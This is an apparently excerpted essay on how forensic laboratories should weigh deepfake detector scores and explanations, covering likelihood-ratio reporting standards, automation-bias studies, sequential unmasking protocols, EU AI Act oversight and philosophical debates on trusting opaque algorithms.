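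How much an explanation should count depends on how much it adds to what people already notice. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps of the influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while heat maps of random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Some of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted.

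In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People's own judgements already contained nearly all the relevant information in those explanations. The researchers could have found this out before testing the explanations, by collecting judgements from people who had not seen them. A forensic laboratory could do the same with its examiners and a set of known clips.

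Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, applied a similar method to deepfake videos, using the judgements of 5,524 people. The detector's predictions contained about 65% of the attainable information about which videos were fake, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people had seen the predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%, less than half of what the predictions alone contained. An examiner who blends a score into a general impression may lose information in the same way. Recording the score's ratio separately avoids this loss.

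Guo, Wu and colleagues then designed an explanation that highlights where an AI's prediction contains information that people usually miss. They tested it on 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI. The AI's help reduced people's average error by 6.9 percentage points with the new highlights, 5.9 with a standard explanation and 6.0 with no explanation. The highlights did not help with a second AI that had less to add. They reduced the error by 5.3 points, below that AI's average of 6.0 across all types of explanation.

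The researchers had disguised two of the houses' features so that the first AI had information the participants lacked. Nobody has tried these highlights on disputed recordings, but the idea suits forensic work. An examiner would learn more from a tool that highlighted a periodic pattern in the sound than from one that highlighted blurred teeth, which the examiner would have noticed anyway.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree with Fok and Weld's view that an explanation must let people verify the answer. They argue that a signal can help without revealing the truth about the item. For example, it can show that the AI is unreliable on this kind of input, so that people rely more on their own knowledge. The split ratio can account for such signals. If a message such as "this score depends mainly on compression" accompanied 10% of the correct alarms and 40% of the false ones, its ratio would be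 0.25, and it would lower the probability from 49% to 20%. The examiner could use the message without verifying it, provided somebody had measured those two rates.

### How European laboratories report the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists worked out how to report such ratios before deepfakes appeared. In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published version 3.0 of its *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*, which applies to every forensic discipline and accepts only the likelihood ratio as a measure of the strength of findings. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute had used this approach in all its departments since 2010.

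The guideline requires balance, logic, robustness and transparency. Balance means evaluating the findings under at least two competing propositions, usually one from each side. Logic means giving the probability of the findings if a proposition is true, never the probability that the proposition is true. Robustness means that the opinion can withstand cross-examination, and transparency means that others can follow how the examiner reached it.

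The sentence "the blurred teeth are consistent with a deepfake" fails the requirement of balance, because blurred teeth are also consistent with ordinary phone footage. An examiner who copied it into a report would have to add how probable the same blur is in a genuine video. Many written rationales consist entirely of such sentences.

ENFSI also asks examiners to assign each possible finding a probability under both propositions in advance. For the shadow, this would mean writing down the 60% and the 5% before drawing any lines. An examiner who chooses the figures after seeing the result may be tempted to pick ones that make it look important.

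Examiners may report the ratio as a number, in words or both. The wording differs between ENFSI's illustrative scale and the Forensic Science Regulator's, as the combined ratios from the assault video show:

| Findings | Combined ratio | ENFSI | Forensic Science Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 8.75 | Weak support for "fake" | Slightly more probable if fake |
| Flag and impossible shadow | 105 | Moderately strong support for "fake" | Much more probable if fake |
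| Flag, impossible shadow and original | 2.1 | Weak support for "fake" | No more probable if fake |

The second ratio is just above a boundary at 100, where the Regulator expects examiners to use their judgement. In the last row, "weak support" for a fake could mislead a jury into doubting the video, although the probability of a fake is 19%. People may also misread weak support for one proposition as support for the other, as ENFSI warns. Giving the number beside the words reduces both risks.

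### The objection that the numbers do not exist

Examiners may reply that nobody has measured how often a detector's correct and false alarms come with an impossible shadow, so the ratio of 12 is a guess. Lund and Iyer (2017), two statisticians at NIST, make a broader version of this objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. They accept that people can use Bayes' rule to update their own beliefs, but argue that the rule requires each person's own likelihood ratio. It therefore doesn't justify a juror multiplying their own prior odds by an expert's ratio, they argue.

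One of their reasons is that "fake" covers many scenarios, and the ratio depends on how probable each one is. Suppose the examiner confirms an impossible shadow in 80% of flagged videos that are wholly synthetic, but in only 5% of flagged face swaps, the same rate as for genuine clips. The 60% in the example is then correct only if about three quarters of the flagged fakes are wholly synthetic. The ratio is 1 for a juror who is sure that any forgery here would be a face swap, and 16 for one who is sure that it would be wholly synthetic.

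Lund and Iyer would still have experts calculate a likelihood ratio, but under several sets of reasonable assumptions, from strict to loose, and show the court how widely the results vary.

In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018), Gittelson, Berger and nine other forensic scientists and statisticians call the objection a straw man, arguing that nobody recommends that jurors adopt an expert's ratio without question. The expert explains the ratio, the lawyers challenge it, and the jury accepts, rejects or adjusts it. They also say the scenarios should come from discussion with both sides. In the assault case, the examiner should ask the defence whether it alleges a face swap or a wholly synthetic video, and report a ratio for that allegation.

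Their reply addresses whose ratio it is, but a ratio can still be very uncertain. Suppose the laboratory has collected only 20 false alarms and the examiner confirmed an impossible shadow in one of them. That is 5%, but with so few clips the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. The ratio for the shadow could then be anywhere from 2.4 to about 470, and the probability of a fake anywhere from 70% to over 99%. Collecting even 20 false alarms would require about 250 genuine clips. Lund and Iyer are right that reporting only "12" would hide this uncertainty. ENFSI and Gittelson and colleagues also recommend testing how much the ratio changes under different assumptions, so the two sides are closer in practice than they appear.

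There is still disagreement about what examiners should do when they have hardly any data. ENFSI allows them to base probabilities on experience if they can justify them and let others inspect the grounds. Gittelson and colleagues go further and argue that examiners should base even a purely qualitative opinion on how probable the findings are under each proposition. They fear that experts without data would otherwise feel free to abandon logic as well.

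The Forensic Science Regulator's compromise is to make the precision of the report depend on the data:

- With a relevant data set of good quality and sufficient size, the examiner gives a number, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more and to one if it is less.
- With limited data that another expert can inspect, the examiner gives an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times", with the matching words.
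- With experience alone, the examiner gives only words, and states that experts with different experience may disagree.

If a combined opinion draws on several of these, the least precise one determines how the examiner reports the whole. Combining a measured ratio of 8.75 for the flag with a guess from experience about the shadow would therefore produce a verbal opinion. The examiner could still report the flag's ratio separately, so the court can see which part came from measurement.

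Experience is a weaker basis for judging deepfakes than for judging evidence such as shoe marks, because an examiner rarely learns for certain whether a disputed video was fake, and the artefacts change with each new generator. A laboratory can partly make up for this by testing its examiners' likelihood ratios on new clips of known origin and scoring them, for example with the log-likelihood-ratio cost. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues) reviews where forensic scientists use this measure and what values to expect.

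If there are no data on an explanation, the examiner can still ask why it would accompany correct alarms more often than false ones. For a claim about a shadow, geometry provides a reason, which supports a ratio above 1 even if its size is uncertain. If there is no such reason, as with a general remark about lighting, the examiner should use a ratio of 1 and report the score as if the tool had given no explanation.

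## In what order should the examiner see the evidence, and who should review the result?

An examiner can count their own findings as separate evidence from a detector's score only if the score did not influence those findings. An examiner who already knows that a tool scored the assault video 0.91 may look harder for faults and accept weaker ones. Forensic scientists faced this problem when computers began to suggest fingerprint and face matches. Their main remedy is to control the order in which an examiner sees information.

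### Fingerprint lists and face labels

When police search a fingerprint database, software returns a ranked list of candidates, and an examiner compares each one with the print from the crime scene. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the ranking affects the examiner. They sent rearranged lists to 23 working examiners, who believed they were normal casework. Each examiner received 160 crime-scene prints, each with 10 or 20 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons across all examiners. About half of the lists contained the true match, placed at or near the top or bottom.

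Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was at the top. Its position had no significant effect on how often they missed it overall (26% at the top, 26% to 31% elsewhere). But they made more mistakes in quick comparisons, where they were more likely to miss a match lower on the list. They made only 49 false identifications, of which 37 may have been clicking errors, and these clustered in the first two places. In four of the 20-candidate lists, an examiner chose a wrong print from the first or second place although the true match was further down. The top candidates were probably also the closest lookalikes, so position may explain only part of this.

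Changing the numerical scores had weaker effects than changing the order, which is mildly reassuring because a deepfake detector gives a score, not a ranked list. But scores did sway people in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Participants thought a candidate looked more like the perpetrator when told that the software had found a closer match, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. In that task, 74% of participants identified an innocent person as the perpetrator.

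Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how such information changes a person's judgement. They asked 376 volunteers whether 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person, and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw no label. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, supposedly from a computer or another human. Every pair carried each label in half the surveys, so the labels contained no information about the correct answer.

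If *H* is the share of true matches that people accept and *F* the share of non-matches that they accept, signal detection theory separates two quantities:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is how well people tell matches from non-matches. The threshold, *c*, is how much similarity they need before they answer "same".

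| Label shown | True matches accepted | Non-matches accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the threshold moved with the label. Benk and Miller found the same kind of shift when people saw an AI's recommendation in word puzzles. The label "fake" could lower the amount of blur an examiner finds suspicious. The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers distrusted other people (18%) than computers (8%).

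Telling examiners to disregard the score is unlikely to be enough. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed an algorithm's labels even when told to ignore them. Poor material may make the problem worse. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that labels had more influence when masks hid part of the face, and heavy compression of a phone video might have the same effect. However, Howard and colleagues' volunteers were not forensic examiners and had nothing at stake.

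### Linear sequential unmasking

The FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, identify several possible sources of bias. A database search had returned Mayfield's print as a candidate. Examiners compared it with the crime-scene print before analysing each print alone, and they knew that Mayfield was on a watch list. The examiners who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion.

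Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure for preventing the suspect's print from influencing how the examiner reads the crime-scene print. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposes a version in which the examiner analyses the crime-scene print alone, records the result with a level of confidence, and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner may then revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, but the laboratory either forbids changes to a confident one or requires extra checks, such as a review by a colleague who doesn't know the result. The paper cites an FBI study in which wrong identifications often involved substantial revisions after the examiner had seen the suspect's print.

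*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the procedure to forensic work that does not compare two samples. Examiners start with the evidence itself and order everything else by three criteria: biasing power (how strongly the information pushes towards a conclusion), objectivity (how little its meaning depends on who reads it) and relevance (how much the task requires it). The least biasing, most objective and most relevant information comes first.

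Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate common kinds of information for biasing power, apparently on a scale from 1 to 5. The crime-scene sample gets 1, fingerprint search output and another examiner's decision each get 4, and a suspect's confession gets 5. They also give the confession the worst rating for relevance, so it should never reach the examiner. They expect the problem with fingerprint searches to extend to other forensic software, but nobody had tested this.

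### A protocol for disputed recordings

Few laboratories seem to have a procedure of this kind for deepfakes. In *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, MacDermott surveyed 59 people in digital forensics and related fields, most of them in the UK, and 86% said their employer had no guidance on deepfakes or that they knew of none. Only 17 of the 59 worked in law enforcement, government or forensic consultancy, so the figure is a rough guide to laboratory practice.

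The protocol below adapts sequential unmasking to a detector that gives explanations. A case manager, who does not examine the recording, runs the detector and holds back the result. The examiner starts with the file, the two competing propositions and the technical facts needed to choose tests, such as the claimed phone model and the app that sent the copy.

1. **Record an opinion from the item.** The examiner inspects and measures the file, then writes down each finding, its weight for "fake" or "genuine", and a level of confidence.
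2. **See the score.** The examiner looks up the likelihood ratio for that score on comparable clips, and records it before reading the tool's reasons.
3. **See the explanation.** The examiner lists its claims and marks those already noted in step 1 and those that nobody could check.
4. **Test the claims.** The examiner measures each checkable claim, and takes the same measurement on similar parts of the recording that the tool did not mention.
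5. **Open the contextual evidence.** The case manager releases the source phone, other recordings and site details one at a time. Witness statements go to the investigator and the court unless the examiner needs them for a technical question.
6. **Log every change of mind.** From step 1 onwards, each entry gives the old opinion, the new one and the information that prompted the change.

For the assault video, the log might look like this:

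| Step | Information | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copied file, sent through a messaging app | No fault found. Very slight support for "genuine", low confidence. Shadows not measured. |
| 2 | Score of 0.91, label "fake" | Ratio of 8.75 for the label on clips sent through the same app. Findings from step 1 unchanged. |
| 3 | Tool cites blurred teeth and an impossible arm shadow | Both claims checkable. Neither noted in step 1. |
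| 4 | Measurements | Teeth blurred, as in much genuine footage. Arm shadow doesn't fit the visible lamp; two other shadows do. |
| 5 | Visit to the street | A second lamp, outside the frame, accounts for the arm shadow. Finding withdrawn. |

The second lamp is a good reason to withdraw a finding because it is a fact about the scene, but a high score would not justify going back and describing the teeth as "suspiciously" blurred. The score should still affect the overall conclusion through its likelihood ratio. The log can show whether it did so this way or by changing what the examiner claimed to have observed.

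The examiner sees the score before the explanation so that they decide how much weight to give it before reading a persuasive paragraph. Among the 381 UK residents, explanations raised trust without improving appropriate reliance. Step 4 is the weak point because the examiner already knows the tool's verdict when testing the claims. A laboratory with enough staff could ask a colleague to measure several shadows without telling them the verdict or which shadow the explanation mentioned. Fingerprint researchers use a similar method, the evidence lineup, which puts the suspect's print among others that do not match. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the biasing power of a lineup at 2 and that of a comparison with the suspect's print alone at 4.

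### Is the order worth its cost?

Withholding information can also deprive the examiner of useful leads. In an hour-long recording with two altered seconds, a heat map or time range could save the examiner days. The protocol delays that lead but doesn't remove it, and a laboratory can shorten the delay for long recordings by setting a time limit on step 1. The examiner should then state in the report that the tool directed them to the passage.

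A harder objection is that the computer's output may be good evidence, so people should use it from the start. Dror and Wertheim thought it unclear whether hiding the computer's ranking would help, and premature to recommend any practice from their study alone. Asking for a first judgement did not improve accuracy in the deepfake experiment in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*. Nobody appears to have tested the full protocol on forensic examiners with disputed recordings, so there is no evidence that it makes their conclusions more accurate.

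The stronger reason for having examiners record an opinion before they see the detector's score is that it keeps the two pieces of evidence separate. If an examiner judges the video after seeing the score, nobody can later work out how much of that judgement came from the video. A recorded first opinion also lets the laboratory measure how often its examiners wrongly follow the detector.

Asking examiners for a judgement before showing them the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Like the compulsory wait that Vasconcelos and colleagues mention, it can discourage people from following right advice as well as wrong advice. Suppose an examiner and a detector disagree on 40 clips, and the detector is right on 30. If forcing makes the examiner ten percentage points less likely to follow the detector on every clip, it prevents one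 error and causes three. Forcing does more good than harm only if it reduces acceptance of wrong advice by more than acceptance of right advice, or if the detector is usually wrong when the two disagree.

Forcing also takes time, and examiners short of time may complete the steps without thinking. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people under time pressure relied more on the algorithm, so an examination just before a hearing is especially risky. A laboratory that screens thousands of files cannot follow six steps for each. It could use the detector to select files for examination and keep the full protocol for those that may become evidence. The case manager should mix in some files that the detector did not flag, or examiners will know that every file they receive has a high score.

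### Sign-off, second examiners and selective review

In the simplest form of review, a senior colleague reads the finished report and signs it. This is a formality if the reviewer sees only the conclusion and the tool's explanation, because both support the same answer. The reviewer is supposed to catch errors, but *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* summarises experiments in which people tended to follow a face-matching algorithm even when it was wrong. To check the report properly, the reviewer needs the original file, the log, enough time to repeat a measurement, and the power to refuse to sign. The laboratory can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting reports with known mistakes. If about 5% of its reports contain an error and a reviewer has approved 200 in a row, that reviewer has probably missed about ten.

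An independent second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first examiner's conclusion or the detector's score. Quigley-McBride and colleagues consider verification most effective when it is blind, because verifiers who know a colleague's opinion tend to agree with it. They also cite a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time, so a second opinion is useful even when nobody is biased. A second examination roughly doubles the cost and will not catch a fake good enough to fool both examiners.

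Howard and colleagues mention a stricter arrangement, in which the examiner never sees the algorithm's result and a third person combines it with the examiner's opinion. This best protects the examiner's opinion from the algorithm's influence, but someone else then has to test the claims in the explanation.

Laboratories can save effort by reviewing only the cases in which examiner and detector disagree, but they would then miss the errors that both make. In Rettinger and colleagues' test, the investigator and FaceOnLive disagreed on 35 of the 150 images. A second examiner reviewing only those 35 would never have seen the three images that both got wrong. Newer generators could make such joint errors more common, so a laboratory that works this way should also review a random sample of agreements. For a recording on which a verdict may depend, as in the assault trial, it should use a blind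 second examiner even when examiner and detector agree.

### When the examiner and the detector disagree

No fixed rule for settling disagreements between an examiner and a detector would suit all material. When the investigator and FaceOnLive disagreed, the investigator was right in 29 of 35 cases. On still deepfake faces, the University of Florida's best result for detectors was 97%, while people did no better than chance. If their errors were unrelated, the detector would be right in about 97% of disagreements. The laboratory should therefore start from its own results on comparable footage.

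If the detector labels a recording "fake" and the examiner has found no evidence of fakery, the examiner should check how often the detector flags genuine clips with the same compression, and then test the explanation's claims. A claim that fails its test is evidence against the label, as the failed shadow check was in the worked example.

If the detector labels the recording "genuine" but the examiner has measured a fault, the label does not overturn the measurement. The label is weak evidence unless the detector has caught fakes from current generators in tests. The examiner should still look for an innocent cause of the fault, such as a second lamp.

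The laboratory should choose its detectors before anyone sees a result and report every run, rather than try more detectors until one agrees with the examiner. If five detectors each flag 8% of genuine clips and their errors are unrelated, at least one will flag a genuine clip 34% of the time. If a disagreement remains after these checks, a second examiner should look at the recording without knowing who reached which verdict. The report should then describe the disagreement, even if the examination cannot settle the question.

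### What the report should disclose

General forensic standards cover part of this. Besides the SWGDE and ENFSI guidance, there is ISO 21043, the international standard for forensic science, with separate parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting. A report that relies on a detector also needs enough detail for another expert to repeat the work and challenge it:

- **The tool:** its name, version, settings and threshold, the hash of the file submitted, and the score from every run, including runs with other detectors.
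- **Validation:** the number and source of the test clips, their compression, the generators and their release dates, the error rates at the threshold, and the results for scores near the one in the case.
- **The explanation:** how the tool produced it, whether it came from the same model and run as the score, and whether anyone tested its faithfulness.
- **The claims:** which ones the examiner tested, the result of each test, and whether the examiner had noticed the feature before the tool mentioned it.
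- **The order of work:** what the examiner knew at each step, every change of opinion, and what each reviewer knew.
- **Limits:** the kinds of manipulation and footage that the tests did not cover.

Under the Forensic Science Regulator's rules on precision, the laboratory would report the ratio of 8.75 for the assault video as "about 9 times more probable if the video is fake", provided that it had enough good data. The 0.91 belongs in the technical record, with a warning that it is not a probability, because leaving it out would make the work harder to check. If it appeared alone in the summary, a jury might read it as a 91% chance.

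### The EU's human-oversight duty

The EU's AI Act will legally require some human oversight of these tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

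The examples of high-risk systems on the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page include tools that police use to check whether pictures offered as evidence are deepfakes. Tools that only sort files before anyone assesses the files' reliability are mostly outside that category. This reading is provisional because the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) are not final. The examples concern law enforcement, so a detector that only defence experts use may not count as high-risk.

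The duty does not apply until 2 December 2027, the start date that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set for this category. A detector already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 14 does not prescribe an order of work or a blind second examiner. It requires two competent people to confirm a result separately, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and with exceptions for the police. The duty about automation bias is also weak protection, because people followed an algorithm's labels even when researchers had told them not to. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. One such design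 is a detector that shows its verdict and heat map as soon as someone opens a file. Providers could hide both until the examiner has entered an opinion, but until they do, a colleague has to run the tool.

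## Is tested accuracy enough, or must a detector also be explained?

Without anyone understanding how a detector reaches its scores, a laboratory can measure its error rates, hide its verdict until the right moment and log every change of opinion. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether these safeguards are enough to justify relying on the detector.

The disagreement matters most when the tests may no longer apply. Suppose the defence in the assault case says the video came from a generator released after the laboratory's last test. In that test, the detector flagged 70% of the fakes and 8% of the genuine clips, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 8.75. Nobody knows how many of the new generator's fakes the detector would flag. If it flags 20%, the ratio for this allegation is 2.5, and if it flags 8%, the same rate as for genuine clips, the flag is no evidence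 for the allegation.

### Trusting a good record

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrates it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too, which you can't assume when an unreliable machine makes a good cup by luck.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. Nobody can follow and check every step of a large computation. If justified belief required that, scientists would be justified in believing very few simulation results. Durán and Formanek hold that people may believe a result if a reliable simulation produced it.

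Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require people to show that the process is reliable. They accept four kinds of grounds, which are testing the program against mathematics and observation, checking whether different models agree, the record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own and testing much stronger. *From understanding to justifying* applies the approach to forensic science and argues that it justifies belief in AI comparisons of voices and faces. Deepfake detection is a harder case, because developers keep releasing new generators.

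Medicine offers some support for reliabilism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Surgeons harmed patients by performing radical mastectomies on the plausible but untested theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add an argument against relying on explanations: a heat map comes from a second piece of software, which the user understands no better than the original algorithm. An examiner could reply that the map can be tested by covering the highlighted region and checking whether the detector's output changes. But trusting the map because it passed a test is a reliabilist argument.

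Durán and Jongsma do not think an algorithm's reliability is enough to decide what to do. Two doctors may both believe an algorithm's warning that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, yet one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

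A reliabilist would not simply apply the ratio of 8.75 to the new generator. Durán and Formanek expect a reliable process to stay reliable only in similar situations, and a new generator may not be similar enough.

### Models that people can follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which developers constrain so that people can follow the calculation. An added explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. If it matches 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of the explanations don't match. Heat maps can be even less informative. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical.

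Rudin denies that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. A model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require suppliers to report how accurate interpretable methods are. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) want a presumption in favour of interpretable AI in criminal cases, which would require the government to justify any exception.

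The COMPAS result may not apply to deepfakes. COMPAS uses facts with ordinary meanings, such as age, whereas a deepfake detector starts from pixel values. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* describes black boxes as predictably less accurate in settings like the criminal system. The speech detector built from five named faults is close to Rudin's ideal, but it performed well below the best speech detectors. A ban that applied only where an interpretable model was equally accurate would leave those better detectors on the market. Under the weaker proposal, courts would at least learn how much accuracy they would lose by insisting on the interpretable model.

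Rudin's argument is stronger when it concerns combining a score with outside information. A judge who does not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime cannot tell how far to adjust its score. An examiner who has measured blurred teeth faces the same problem if nobody knows whether the detector's score already reflects the blur. The laboratory can measure the overlap between the score and the examiner's measurement, but this takes many clips, whereas an interpretable detector would show it directly.

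An interpretable detector can still fail on new generators, but it can show what went wrong. The speech detector wrongly favoured "genuine" for the average fake in SpoofCeleb. The values for each sub-model show that the energy sub-model caused the drop from the ASVspoof 2019 result, while the changes in the other four nearly cancelled each other out. A laboratory would therefore know which measurement to recalibrate or remove.

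### Reasons that people can contest

Some lawyers think people affected by a decision are owed reasons, however accurate the system is. In an article from Duke Law School (2026), the law professor Brandon Garrett says that people are entitled to notice and a chance to be heard before the government takes their life, liberty or property. "A black box system offers no notice," Garrett says. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that people need the rationale for a decision to question it.

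*Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* reports interviews with people in the US criminal justice system. Three participants discussed the constitutional problem. One would exclude evidence from an algorithm whose design nobody understands, because "the law depends on reason, not on assumptions". The other two were concerned but did not expect courts to exclude all such evidence.

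Human experts may not know their own reasons, which is a difficulty for this view. Searston and Chin, in *The Legal and Scientific Challenge of Black Box Expertise*, note that lawyers widely expect forensic examiners to explain their opinions, although research suggests that people have little insight into the information behind their decisions. A rule requiring a true account of inner reasoning could therefore exclude many examiners as well as detectors.

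Requiring claims that the other side can test would be more workable. Justice Speakers Institute's *AI Evidence and Due Process* likewise argues that explainability is not the only issue. In the assault case, the prosecution could contest the error rates by asking which generators the laboratory tested, and contest the claim that a shadow is impossible by finding a second street lamp. But disproving an unfaithful explanation about blurred teeth would leave the score standing, because the explanation had no part in producing it. A right to an explanation could therefore leave people with nothing useful to challenge.

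It also matters who is owed the reasons. The flag on the assault video helps the defendant and harms the complainant, who is not clearly covered by Garrett's argument about government power. If the detector had labelled the video "genuine", the defendant would need to know its reasons in order to contest them, but a "genuine" verdict usually comes with fewer reasons.

### Should the examiner defer to a better detector?

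Suppose tests show that a detector outperforms the examiner on similar footage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, Bjerring and Busch (2020) argue that doctors would have a presumptive duty to align their verdicts with those of an AI system that outperformed them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a similar view of authorities in general, called pre-emption, in which an authority's judgement replaces a person's own reasons. She took the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, as *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains.

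The main argument for pre-emption is accuracy. If a detector is right on 90 of 100 clips and an examiner on 70, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 34 clips, and the detector will be right on 27 of those. An examiner who always defers will be right on 90 clips, while one who overrides the detector in a random third of the disagreements will be right on only about 83. But an examiner who overrides it six times, on strong evidence, and is right five times will be right on 94. Pre-emption is therefore the better policy only for people who cannot tell when they have such evidence.

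*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) reviews objections by Jennifer Lackey and other critics to the view that people should set aside their own reasons and defer to an authority. The critics argue that an authority may not have considered everything a lay person knows, and that people who have set aside their own reasons may be unable to recognise a bad authority. Forrai's *Episztemikus tekintély* cites Lackey's argument that this view allowed doctors to touch female patients inappropriately.

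Lange thinks that AI makes these problems worse. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered their reasons, and it may give them no new reasons in return. On Lange's alternative, an AI's output is one reason among others. Users should defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference in any of these situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system was validated.
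- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) makes the stronger claim that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate they are.

In the assault case, the new generator is a reason not to defer to the detector. The missing phone, if the police find it, and any witness would also be reasons, because the detector had access only to the video and its verdict cannot replace evidence it never received. Pre-emption is more plausible for the narrower question of what the pixels show. An examiner already practises a limited form of it when they report only the stronger of two likelihood ratios because nobody knows how far the two ratios' errors overlap.

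Lange's rule also has a weakness, because a user who can only defer or withhold deference isn't weighing the output with other reasons. With a likelihood ratio, the examiner can give the flag a weight of 8.75 or 2.5 without accepting or rejecting the verdict.

### Applying a general error rate to one recording

Every recording belongs to many classes, and a detector can have a different error rate in each. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. Suppose the laboratory sorts its test clips more and more finely:

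| Test clips | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone clips sent through the app | 700 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 | 8.75 |
| The same, filmed at night | 130 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 4.3 |
| The same, with someone shouting | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2.4 |

The clips in the last row are the most like the assault video, but that row has the least data. With only 20 genuine clips, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The first row has plenty of data but includes many clips filmed in daylight. More testing would help, but the laboratory could always divide the clips into narrower groups, with less data in each.

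A faithful explanation can help the examiner choose between the rows. If tests show that the detector's scores depend on compression and mouth movement but not on clothing, the laboratory should sort its clips by those two features and ignore clothing. It can learn what the scores depend on from many clips before the case arises, and the explanation doesn't have to persuade anyone that a particular verdict is right.

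### When conditions change unnoticed

Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) answers the philosopher Paul Humphreys's objection that one sufficiently serious error can end trust in an algorithm even if its overall accuracy hardly changes. For example, a face-matching system that is nearly always right might identify an innocent person as a suspect. Durán would first ask whether the error was random. If the same serious error recurs in independent runs under similar conditions, it is probably systematic.

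This check is of little use to an examiner with a disputed video. Many detectors give the same score every time they process the same file, and the examiner does not know whether that score is wrong.

Durán's advice to suspend trust when conditions change is more relevant. When people began wearing masks, users of face recognition had reason to stop trusting it until the masks came off or somebody adapted the method. Durán compares this with recognising a barn, which people can do reliably on a clear day but perhaps not in fog. By the same reasoning, the examiner should suspend trust in the detector on videos from the new generator until the laboratory has tested it on them. But masks and fog are visible, whereas a fake from a new generator may look like any other phone video, and Durán's rule does not help the examiner notice the change.

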